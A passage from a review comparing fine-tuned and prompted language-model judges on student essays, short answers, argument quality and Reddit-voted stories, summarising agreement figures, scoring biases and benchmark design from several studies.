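The worst fine-tuned judge (0.716) scores well above the best prompted one (0.506). Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scores 0.738, while prompted GPT-4, a much stronger model, scores 0.474. Llama 3 8B gives the cleanest comparison because the table includes both versions of it. It scores 0.452 when prompted and 0.789 when fine-tuned.

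Prompted judges do worst on task 1, scored from 2 to 12, and task 7, scored from 0 to 30. On these two tasks GPT-4 with examples reaches 0.280 and 0.257, while the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reaches 0.821 and 0.837. GPT-4 can tell good answers about a text from bad ones, so it can probably judge a seventh-grader's story too. Its low agreement more likely comes from not having learned what a typical 17 out of 30 looks like.

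With plain instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max both gave lower scores than the human raters. Jin and colleagues then told the models to explain why an essay should not get the next score down or the next score up. This helped, and asking only about the lower score helped more, because it made the models look for the essay's strengths and so grade less harshly. So part of the gap comes from the models' severity, though QWK alone can't show how much.

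GPT-5.5 scored higher than any prompted judge in the table, but it was tested on only one of the five splits of the data. It scored 0.562 on that split, compared with 0.808 for the best of the trained Qwen3.5 models. Jin and colleagues included GPT-5.5 mainly as a benchmark for written feedback and did not try to improve its scoring, so it could probably score higher. But their prompting technique added only 0.03 to 0.06 for the other two models, and GPT-5.5 would need a gain of about 0.25, roughly four times the larger of those, to match the Qwen3.5 model.

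### How reinforcement learning trains an essay scorer

Before training, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 0.334 on that split, far below GPT-5.5. Training it to reproduce the human scores, as most earlier work did, brought its average over all five splits to 0.784, and reinforcement learning brought it to 0.802.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes eight responses to each essay. Each consists of feedback followed by a score and earns a reward according to how close the score $\hat{s}$ is to the human score $s$:

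$$r = -\frac{|s - \hat{s}|}{0.1\,M}$$

$M$ is the width of the task's scale. Missing by one point lowers the reward by 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, but by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 60. Training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Imitation training, like plain cross-entropy, doesn't account for the size of a miss. This difference may explain the improvement, which is small compared with the gain from any kind of training.

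The best version scores 0.803, almost equal to Uto's estimate of 0.805 for a judge that errs as much as one human rater. This is well below the ceiling of 0.926 for a perfect judge.

Writing feedback before scoring barely changed the ASAP model's agreement with human raters, which was 0.8043 with feedback and 0.8036 without. Learning to write feedback raised agreement much more for Prometheus, which had to apply rubrics it had never seen. The ASAP model sees the same eight tasks in training and testing, so it can learn to go straight from essay to score. Jin and colleagues suggest that it did, because its feedback got worse as its scores improved. When GPT-5.5 checked the feedback against 166 yes-or-no criteria, the share met fell from 0.70 before training to 0.56 after. Adding a reward for good feedback raised that share to 0.84 without reducing scoring accuracy. A trained judge's comments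 therefore may not explain its score.

### A closer result, and why

In one comparison on ASAP, fine-tuned BERT agreed with human raters only slightly better than prompted GPT-4 did. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, fine-tuned BERT on three-fifths of the essays and obtained an average QWK of 0.545. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 (June 2023 version) reached 0.499 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached 0.454.

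GPT-4's figure is in line with the table above, but BERT's is not. Uto's BERT judge reached 0.752 on the same collection, while Hou and colleagues' version did reasonably well on some tasks (0.741 on task 1) and badly on others (0.331 on task 3). Their result shows that fine-tuning can go wrong, and a team without much experience of it may gain little over a prompted model.

Hou and colleagues also tried prompted judges on ELLIPSE, with a prompt that included some statistics about each essay. Mistral 7B reached 0.454 and GPT-4 only 0.345, which is surprising because Mistral 7B can run on a single graphics card. Uto's fine-tuned BERT reached 0.538 on ELLIPSE, so fine-tuned models probably agree better with human raters here too. The two papers don't settle it, though, because Uto's figure is an average over six separate qualities, while Hou and colleagues asked for one overall score.

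### Fine-tuning with a few hundred TOEFL essays

ASAP supplies thousands of training essays, far more than most schools have, but a judge can also learn from the smaller ETS set. Gayed describes an earlier study in which he and Wang fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the ETS essays. Their best version reached a QWK of 0.78 and beat both GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and GPT-4 under the same conditions.

Gayed then repeated the exercise with open models, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each training example contained the official rubric, the task and the essay, and the model learned to answer with only a score, such as 3.5. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, reached a QWK of 0.828 on 360 essays after training on only 120. About 91% of its scores were within half a point of the human score. It also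 beat Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, after the same training.

A version of Gemma trained on all 480 essays reached 0.702 on the full TOEFL11 collection without having seen any of its eight tasks, but its errors varied with the writers' first language. This score is not directly comparable with 0.828, because TOEFL11 has only three bands. On the same three bands, GPT-3, given instructions but no examples, reached 0.388 on the whole collection, and two GPT models fine-tuned on 3,192 TOEFL11 essays reached 0.81 on others from the same eight tasks. The three results fall in the expected order, but GPT-3 predates GPT-4, so its score is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do on these essays.

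### Is it the training or the architecture?

Many of the fine-tuned judges in this field are encoders such as BERT, while nearly all prompted judges are decoder-only models such as GPT and Llama, which read from left to right and predict the next word. So the advantage of fine-tuned judges could come from the type of model rather than the fine-tuning. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) makes a similar argument. It combines 890 results from eight studies of short-answer scoring, all on the same ten exam questions for American schoolchildren, and reports that decoder-only models fall below encoders by 0.37.

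That number is easy to misread as a difference in QWK. Hardy first transformed every QWK value, written $\kappa$, with the Fisher transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

Hardy estimates the difference at about 0.39 on this stretched scale. The corresponding gap in QWK depends on the encoder's own QWK. An encoder at 0.75 has a $z$ of 0.97. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.58, which converts back to a QWK of 0.53, so the gap is about 0.22. For an encoder at 0.90, the gap is about 0.11. Converting the 0.39 itself back to QWK gives 0.37, but the gap is that large only if the encoder's QWK is about 0.37 or lower, which would leave the decoder no better than chance. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of his estimates and not their size.

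Even the direction of the gap may have little to do with architecture. By the counts in Hardy's appendix, all 320 encoder results came from fine-tuned models, whereas 490 of the 570 decoder results came from prompting. His statistical model allows for differences between training methods, but because no encoder was prompted, it can separate the effect of training method from that of architecture only through the few decoders that were fine-tuned. One study of prompted older models, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, supplies 360 of the 890 results. Hardy found errors in that study and in one other. When he left both out, the estimated gap shrank, and in eight of his nine alternative models it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

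A direct test is to fine-tune both kinds of model on the same answers. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, did this for the same ten questions:

| Judge | Kind of model | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with the rubric | decoder | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | decoder | 0.76 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | encoder | 0.76 |
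| BERT, fine-tuned | encoder | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1, rubric and ten examples of each score | decoder | 0.63 |

On the ASAP essays too, fine-tuned decoders do about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-based scorer, or better. Jin and colleagues retrained NPCR, a strong BERT-based scorer, on one split of the essays, and it reached 0.788. Their decoder trained to reproduce scores reached 0.785, and their decoder trained with reinforcement learning reached 0.804. Most of the advantage of fine-tuned models comes from training on scored examples, and little or none comes from the architecture.

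Short answers, however, differ from essays in both length and scoring. The responses average between about 24 and 59 words, and raters score them for correct content and reasoning, not for writing quality, so they can be hard for software in ways that essays are not. One question asks students to name a character trait of a girl in a story and give a detail that supports it. Human raters agree on the scores almost perfectly, at 0.97, but GPT-4 reached only 0.50. In his own trials, Hardy found that models often accepted a passing emotion such as "frustrated" as a character trait, even after he explained the difference in the instructions. Across the ten questions, the agreement between human raters did not predict how well the software did.

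### A national school-leaving exam

Essay collections made for research are tidier than the essays pupils write in real exams. Pupils in Austria finish school with a standardised exam, and since 2015 a central committee has set its tasks and rubrics for the whole country. In the German-language exam, each candidate writes two texts, such as a literary interpretation and a letter to a newspaper. Grades run from 1 (best) to 5 (fail).

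For *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), Kubesch, Huber and Havas obtained 173 of these exams from the committee. They dropped 28 for incomplete grades and 44 because software couldn't reliably read the scanned handwriting, which left 101. They then prompted four open models with the official rubric, with poor results. In the first trials, only Llama 3.3 70B used a reasonable range of grades and always answered in the required format. DeepSeek-R1 32B didn't follow the format for 50 of the 101 exams, and Mixtral 8x7B didn't for 44.

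With the rubric alone, Llama 3.3 matched the human expert's final grade on 20.8% of the exams, compared with the 20% expected from picking among the five grades at random. Its QWK was 0.29. Among the later versions, the highest QWK was 0.48 and the highest exact-match rate was 32.8%. The model did better on the longer of the two texts, where its agreement on content reached 0.50. On the shorter text, that agreement never rose above 0.22. Kubesch and colleagues conclude that such models are not accurate enough for real grading.

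The study provides less evidence about frontier models, because the four models it tested are mid-sized. Kubesch and colleagues cite an earlier study of German school essays in which commercial OpenAI models agreed better with teachers than Llama 3 70B and Mixtral did. They decided against fine-tuning, partly because training would have used up many of their 101 exams, so their study doesn't show what fine-tuning would achieve. Gayed's result with 120 essays suggests that fine-tuning might be worth trying with a somewhat larger set of exams, although his essays answered two tasks of one kind and the Austrian exams mix several kinds of text.

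### What rubrics, examples and comparisons add

Prompted judges' results vary widely, partly because of choices the user can control. Li and colleagues synthesized 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. Agreement tended to be higher with stronger models, detailed rubrics and sample essays. It was also higher on standard collections such as ASAP and TOEFL11 than on small sets of classroom writing. Results also differ by discipline, because computer scientists often report their best result, while education researchers are more likely to report all of theirs.

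Li and colleagues treat these as impressions and draw no firm conclusions about causes, because few studies varied one thing at a time. They planned to record which models were fine-tuned but dropped this because many papers left it unclear. Some of the included studies used fine-tuned models, so the 0.97 at the top of the range is not evidence about prompting alone. GPT-4 appears in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, and the search ended in August 2025, so the synthesis mostly describes older models.

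The Austrian study isolated the effect of including graded examples in the prompt. Giving Llama 3.3 the graded exam most similar to the one it was marking raised its QWK from 0.29 to 0.48. Four similar exams gave 0.47, and seven gave 0.38. When the examples were chosen to cover all the grades, QWK was 0.46 with five exams and 0.34 with ten. Kubesch and colleagues suspect that useful information gets lost in a very long prompt. With 101 exams, a difference of a few hundredths isn't meaningful, but QWK dropped for the longest prompts with both ways of choosing examples.

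The order of examples also mattered. In another set-up, the model guessed the grade of each sample exam and received the correct grade before moving on to the next. Its later grades were too low when the samples ran from best to worst, and too high when they ran from worst to best. The model seems to have anchored on the last samples, so a user who adds examples may unintentionally change the judge's severity. Asking the model to reason step by step, with the same samples, lowered QWK from 0.40 to 0.23.

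Examples don't always help on other material. GPT-4 reached 0.474 on ASAP essays with examples in one paper and 0.415 with a rubric in another, but the comparison is weak because the prompts differed in other ways. For short answers, Hardy cites a study in which adding more graded examples improved none of the GPT models and often made them worse.

Hou and colleagues gave the model ten counts from the essay instead of examples, such as the number of different words and the number of sentences, and told it that higher counts usually go with higher grades. This raised Mistral's average on ASAP from 0.454 to 0.492 but lowered GPT-4's slightly, from 0.499 to 0.488. The counts closely resemble the features that Project Essay Grade used in 1966, and most of them rise with length. A judge that relies on them will agree better with raters on ordinary essays but will also be more likely to grade an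 essay highly just because it is long.

Comparing an essay with others can help a judge that hasn't learned the scale, since the other essays show what each score looks like. The clearest figures come from fine-tuned judges, where the gains are small, perhaps because these judges have already learned the scale. Rank-Then-Score, which uses comparisons between essays, reached 0.794 on ASAP, while Jin and colleagues' plain imitation training reached 0.784. The prompts that made DeepSeek and Qwen argue against neighbouring scores apply a similar idea without needing other essays, and they improved the prompted models' agreement with human raters by 0.03 to 0.06. When Jin and colleagues added the two-sided version to reinforcement learning, it raised QWK by only 0.003.

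### Scores that bunch in the middle

Prompted judges often underuse the ends of the scale. In the Austrian trials, Mixtral gave every exam a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 never gave a grade better than a 3. Llama 3.3 used more of the scale, but with the rubric alone it gave far too few 1s and 5s. Kubesch and colleagues added examples of every grade to correct this, but the model still had trouble recognising perfect and failed exams.

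Fine-tuning reduces the overuse of the medium band but doesn't eliminate it. Gayed's fine-tuned Gemma put 60.1% of the TOEFL11 essays in that band, compared with 54.3% for the raters. It agreed with the raters on 84.9% of the medium essays and 73.0% of the high ones, but only 57.6% of the low ones. It put nearly all the other low essays in the medium band.

A good predictor should pull its scores toward the average to some extent. When a rater's score contains error, an essay with a very low score is likely to be a little better than the score suggests, so the best estimate lies closer to the average. If a model's training data included few weak essays, predicting the more common score is also reasonable when the model is unsure. But this doesn't justify giving every essay a 3, which yields a QWK of 0 however good or bad the essays are.

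Milder bunching lowers QWK only a little. If a judge's scores have the right average but only half the spread of the human scores, its QWK is still about 80% of its correlation. The errors mostly affect the few students at either end of the scale, who have little effect on the overall figure. In the Austrian exam, a candidate must normally reach at least a 4 in every section to pass, so a judge that rarely gives a 5, the failing grade, would pass many candidates who should fail.

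## Which agrees better with experts on the quality of arguments?

Few studies have tested both kinds of judge on the same arguments against expert ratings. In the clearest comparison, from April 2026, the best fine-tuned open models agreed with experts slightly better than prompted GPT-4.1 did, but several others did much worse than GPT-4.1. Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies that tested only one kind of judge or used ratings by crowd workers, who may value different things in an argument than experts do.

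### What raters look for

In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed the literature on argumentation and built a taxonomy of argument quality that many later studies use. It has three main dimensions (logical, rhetorical and dialectical), eleven finer ones, and a rating of overall quality. They are easiest to see on an example, such as this made-up argument:

> Our town should ban fireworks. Last summer a rocket blinded my neighbour's six-year-old daughter in one eye, and no display is worth a child's sight.

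Logical quality, or cogency, concerns whether the reasons support the conclusion. Raters ask whether the reasons are believable (local acceptability), whether they bear on the conclusion (local relevance), and whether they are enough to draw it (local sufficiency). If an argument for banning fireworks rests on a believable story about one accident, the injury is relevant to a ban. But one accident doesn't show how often fireworks hurt people, or that a ban would work better than, say, ending private sales. An expert would probably rate the argument low on both sufficiency and cogency.

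Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade an audience. Its finer dimensions are credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of language, and arrangement. The argument does well on all five because the speaker knows the family, the injured child arouses sympathy, the wording is plain and suits the subject, and the demand comes first, followed immediately by the reason.

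Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how well an argument helps people who disagree settle the question. Raters consider whether the audience would accept the use of the argument (global acceptability), whether it helps to reach a conclusion (global relevance), and whether it answers the likely objections (global sufficiency). A town should weigh injuries, but the argument doesn't answer residents who point out that a professional display at a safe distance endangers nobody.

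An expert could rate a vivid, fluent argument with weak evidence high for effectiveness and low for cogency. A judge that responds mainly to vivid, fluent writing would match only the effectiveness rating, and one that only checks the evidence would match only the cogency rating. A single overall mark of "medium" would match neither. A figure for agreement on "argument quality" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dimension people rated and who they were.

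### An early test of prompted models

The main collection of expert ratings is the Dagstuhl corpus, which Wachsmuth's team built from 320 short online debate arguments, ten on each side of 16 topics. Three specialists in computational argumentation, chosen from seven candidates because they agreed most with one another in a pilot, rated each argument low, medium or high on all 15 dimensions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) used the corpus to test two prompted models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) and Google's PaLM 2. It left out GPT-4 because of its cost.

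They also recruited 108 undergraduates as novice raters and gave them simpler definitions of the dimensions. They obtained at least three novice ratings for 248 of the arguments. Where they had more than three, they kept the three that agreed best, which makes the novices look more consistent than they were. The models received either the experts' definitions or the novices' definitions, and in some versions they also had to explain their ratings.

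The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would produce. Alpha was only 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the novices. It was 0.25 between experts and novices, so the two groups were applying somewhat different standards. Repeated runs of the same model agreed far better, at 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 to 0.99 for PaLM 2, though this shows only that each model was consistent with itself.

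To compare the models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used only the arguments that all three experts, or all three novices, had rated the same. For the experts, this left between 53 and 136 arguments, depending on the dimension. These are probably the clearest cases, so agreement may well be lower on the rest of the corpus.

PaLM 2 generally agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did. Its highest alpha was 0.71, on appropriateness and on global relevance. The models also did comparatively well on credibility, emotional appeal, reasonableness and overall quality. But agreement depended heavily on the model and the prompt, and alpha for appropriateness ranged from 0.06 to 0.71. PaLM 2 also gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content rules blocked arguments on topics such as pornography.

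The models did worst on sufficiency, and GPT-3.5's alpha with the experts was negative for both local and global sufficiency. That looks like a failure of logic, since sufficiency is where the fireworks argument fails, but it may partly be leniency. The experts gave identical ratings for global sufficiency on 136 arguments, more than for any other dimension, yet their alpha there was just 0.17. This usually means that most items got the same rating, which for short online posts was probably "low". GPT-3.5, when given the experts' definitions, strongly favoured "medium". A judge that rates arguments "medium" wherever the experts rate them "low" gets a negative alpha even if it could rank the arguments correctly.

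### Does adding a model make human ratings more reliable?

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also added model ratings to the human ones and recalculated agreement across the whole group. Adding one run of PaLM 2 lowered agreement in the expert group from 0.40 to 0.37, but two runs brought it back to 0.40 and five raised it to 0.50. In the novice group, agreement fell from 0.37 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.45. Adding one run of GPT-3.5 lowered agreement in the expert group to 0.32. They conclude that a strong model can be a valuable extra annotator.

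The figures don't really support that conclusion. Alpha is roughly the average agreement across all pairs of raters. Three experts make three pairs, but adding five runs of PaLM 2 makes 28, of which ten pair the model with itself. Suppose the experts agree with each other at 0.40, the model agrees with each expert at 0.30, and its runs agree with each other at 0.98. Adding one run would lower the average to 0.35, but adding five would raise it to about 0.55, even though the model agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other. The single-run result is more informative: PaLM 2 agreed with the experts a little less than they agreed among themselves. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that repeated runs can replace separate annotators.

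### Fine-tuned and prompted judges on the same expert ratings

The Dagstuhl corpus is small for training. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) tested how well software could predict the corpus's ratings from features such as sentiment and pronoun use. These features seemed useful for the logical and dialectical dimensions, but the corpus was too small to reveal more complex features. Its better arguments also tended to be longer, so a scorer could do fairly well by rewarding length.

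Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with modern models in *ArgBench*. They fine-tuned eight open models on part of the Dagstuhl corpus and tested them on arguments about other topics. They gave GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the same test with instructions but no examples. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the open models on the benchmark's 45 other argumentation tasks, without any Dagstuhl ratings.

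The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels low, medium and high. A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. Guessing at random among three equally common labels gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33. Unlike QWK, macro-F1 ignores the order of the labels.

| Judge | Fine-tuned on Dagstuhl ratings | Fine-tuned on the other 45 tasks |
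|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.562 | 0.477 |
| Mistral 22B | 0.554 | 0.529 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.542 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.513 | 0.562 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.512 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.388 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.381 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.377 | 0.419 |
| **GPT-4.1, prompted** | 0.504 | 0.504 |

Five of the eight models trained on expert ratings beat GPT-4.1, two of them by less than 0.01, and the other three scored well below it. On ASAP essays, by contrast, even the weakest fine-tuned judge scored far above every prompted one. Training raised Mistral 22B from 0.343 with plain instructions to 0.554, but lowered Qwen3 32B from 0.467 to 0.388. Before training, Mistral gave the middle label in 83% of cases across this task and a similar one, so learning to use the whole scale may explain much of its gain.

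The best trained models' lead of 0.058 is also uncertain. The test set holds about 1,000 ratings, but each argument is rated on many dimensions, so the ratings cover only about a fifth of the corpus and a few topics. GPT-4.1 might also have done better with examples, since four examples raised its average across all nine of the benchmark's quality tasks from 0.440 to 0.477. With examples and no training, Qwen3 32B reached 0.502 on the Dagstuhl ratings, level with GPT-4.1 without examples.

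DeepSeek-R1 32B tied for the best score without training on any Dagstuhl ratings. This gives some support to *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), which proposed fine-tuning general models on many argument-related tasks and on theories of argument so that they could assess new kinds of quality. However, only four of the eight models trained this way beat GPT-4.1, and Qwen3 32B did worse than guessing.

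Ajjour and colleagues don't break these scores down by dimension, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning helps with sufficiency, the dimension on which the earlier prompted models did worst.

### What the crowd ratings add

Crowd ratings are much more plentiful. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters on 71 topics for IBM. Ten crowd workers read each argument and said whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech. An argument's score is the share who said yes, weighted towards workers who tended to agree with others. The fireworks argument would probably do well on this question.

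To find out what the scores reflect, Gretz and colleagues had three experts rate 100 of the arguments on ten of the taxonomy's dimensions. Arguments with high crowd scores also got better expert ratings on every dimension. The gap between the top and bottom fifths was largest for global relevance (0.72 on a scale of 1 to 3) and effectiveness (0.64). What crowd workers and experts value therefore overlaps, but matching the crowd is better evidence that a judge recognises relevant, persuasive arguments than that it recognises well-supported ones.

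A fine-tuned BERT judge correlated with the crowd scores at 0.52 on topics it had not seen, compared with 0.21 for a rule that simply preferred longer arguments. This is better than it looks, because the scores are very noisy. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten workers into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. The usual formula for doubling the number of raters gives the full score a reliability of

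$$\frac{2 \times 0.42}{1 + 0.42} \approx 0.59$$

A perfect judge could score at most about 0.77, the square root of that figure, so BERT reached roughly two thirds of the maximum. A related BERT-based scorer in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reached 0.49 on crowd scores for the collection that supplied the Dagstuhl arguments.

Prompted models seem to do worse than BERT on the IBM data. Ajjour and colleagues used the scores to pair arguments and asked models which argument in each pair was better. Of the three open models with separate results on this task, the best, Llama 3.3 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.546, where guessing gives about 0.50. BERT's correlation of 0.52 corresponds to choosing the higher-scored argument in about two out of three random pairs, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The comparison is loose, since BERT's figure covers all the test arguments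 together, while the pairs only match arguments on the same topic. It also doesn't include frontier models.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, cite an earlier finding in the same direction, that GPT-3.5 was worse at ranking arguments than specialised trained models. They prompted 12 open models to compare arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The dataset has 1,271 arguments and 13,952 pairs, and one crowd worker judged each pair. They converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Scores from the best judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with three examples per topic, had a correlation of 0.473 with the crowd's scores. This judge gave the same answer as the worker (A, B or a tie) 53% of the time, compared with 46% to 48% for a rule that always gave the same answer.

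That judge's correlations were almost identical on the three dimensions, at 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. It may be equally good at all three, or the workers, the model or both may have formed one general impression of each argument and used it for every question. Ratings from experts who had carefully separated the dimensions could distinguish these explanations, but this dataset has none.

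### Judging whole debate speeches

Short arguments leave little room for structure or the development of a case. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 prompted models on 631 opening speeches that averaged 614 words. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older software, including GPT-2 and IBM's Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. They rated carefully but did not use the taxonomy, and their single score combines evidence, style and persuasiveness.

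The strongest models ranked the speeches much as people did, with a Kendall's tau above 0.5 against the average human score. Some agreed with individual annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5 72B agreed with them even more. More capable models weren't always better judges, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than several smaller ones. Part of the task was fairly easy, because a judge can get much of the way to agreement by telling an expert's speech from one by GPT-2, which is easier than ranking two competent speeches.

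Strong models gave lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by software. Qwen2.5 72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as the annotators did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average for them. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging the scores of 15 people may smooth out the extremes seen in a single judge's scores. The models also ranked the sources of the speeches somewhat differently than people did, which rescaling the scores can't correct.

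Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write new speeches, and five of the best model judges rated them above those of the expert debaters. No people rated the new speeches. GPT-4.1's speeches each had an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the debaters' were transcripts of spoken English, so the judges may have been rewarding tidy prose. The study did not test fine-tuned judges such as Prometheus, which might share this preference or learn to discount it.

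## Does training on writing preferences beat prompting for literary prose?

Trained judges beat prompted frontier models in the two main comparisons on literary prose, both from 2025, but by much less than on student essays. In LitBench, the best trained judges picked the story that Reddit readers preferred 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best prompted model. On the Writing Quality benchmark, WQRM, a small trained judge, averaged 74.3% and OpenAI's o3 averaged 64.3%. However, o3 scored higher on three of the benchmark's five test sets, so WQRM's lead comes entirely from the other two.

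### Turning Reddit votes into labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) draws its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas, others reply with short stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair contains two stories written for the same idea, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards. LitBench was an early benchmark of this kind, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced another, WritingPreferenceBench, within months.

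Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, and pairs in which the gap was less than a quarter of the winner's total. The least popular winner in the test set has 14 upvotes, so a label can depend on a difference of only four upvotes.

The winner was also longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have done fairly well by always picking the longer story. Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until shorter stories won as often as longer ones. To test whether the filtering mattered, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on less carefully filtered data. Without the rule about posting times, its accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. With that rule but without balancing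 for length, it reached 70% but strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs. The fully filtered set worked better than these looser sets, which were far larger at 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs.

LitBench's labels come from Reddit readers' votes, although *UniCreative* (2026), a later paper on training models to write, describes them as the work of experts. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that popular stories often had a twist or a clever joke, such as one in which a tyrant queen defeats her opponents by being absurdly polite. Losing stories were usually grammatical but tended to be dry or confusing. The editor of a literary magazine might well choose differently. Fein and colleagues also point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote partly for social reasons.

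### Trained and prompted judges on LitBench

Fein and colleagues trained scalar reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and generative reward models that answer "A" or "B". They compared both kinds with ten prompted models, some of which appear below.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| **Trained on LitBench** | |
| Llama 8B, scalar | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, generative, verdict only | 78% |
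| Generative, reasoning before the verdict | 72% |
| **Prompted** | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

Training greatly improved small models. Llama and Qwen models of the same sizes as the trained ones scored below 60% when only prompted. The trained judges beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model from February 2025, by five points. With 2,480 pairs, each score has a sampling margin of just under two points either way, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

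The prompted models had a fair chance. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts, tested them on 500 training pairs, and used the results to choose one for each model family. Three of the six told the model to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. They also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because prompted judges can favour whichever text comes first. Still, a sentence about what Reddit users like conveys much less about their taste than the more than 40,000 examples used to train the other judges. The trained judges may have learned how much this forum enjoys a twist ending, which would help them on this test but could mislead them about other fiction.

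It is also unclear how far above 78% a judge could score. When two raters have scored the same essays, researchers can estimate the best agreement a judge could reach. LitBench has only one vote total per story, so nobody knows how often a second group of readers would choose the same winner.

The judge that reasoned before its verdict was 72% accurate, worse than the judges that gave only a verdict. Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps in mathematics and code but adds noise when judging the quality of stories. Another possible cause is that this judge learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which agrees with the votes only 70.2% of the time. The judge may have picked up GPT-4.1's way of assessing stories along with its mistakes. Writing feedback first did help Prometheus, but GPT-4 had supplied both the feedback and the labels in its training data, so the two were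 likely to be consistent. Judges that discussed the plot were right more often, while most other features of their explanations had little to do with accuracy.

A newer experiment suggests that a judge needs a lot of training on stories to gain this much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two open models on 60,000 pairs that mixed LitBench stories with chat, code, mathematics and safety. Their best method raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on LitBench from 67.0% to 69.6%, and a smaller Qwen3 model's from 62.8% to 65.7%. Both remained well below 78%. The training method also differed, so the mixture of data may not be the only reason for the gap.

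### Forty-six readers and stories by GPT

All of LitBench's training stories came from Reddit, while developers mostly want a judge for stories that models write. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 ideas, scored them with the Llama 8B judge, and showed the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each idea to 46 crowd workers from the United States and Britain. Between 10 and 13 workers read each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted their choices no better than chance.

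A gap of 57% to 41% is small for the best and worst of 64 stories, but these are percentages of individual readers' choices, and readers disagree. If six in ten people prefer one story of a pair, even a perfect judge will match only 60% of their choices. Stories that similar models write from the same idea may also differ little in quality. So the study shows that the trained judge learned something that carries over to machine-written stories, though with only 40 ideas the size of its advantage over Claude is uncertain. The workers were ordinary readers, like the voters on Reddit, so their choices can't show whether a novelist or an editor would agree with the judge.

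### Learning from professional editors

Preferences can be collected from experts by having them edit. When a good editor revises a paragraph, the revision should be better than the draft, and the two differ only in what the editor changed. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and named the resulting collection LAMP (*Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 2025).

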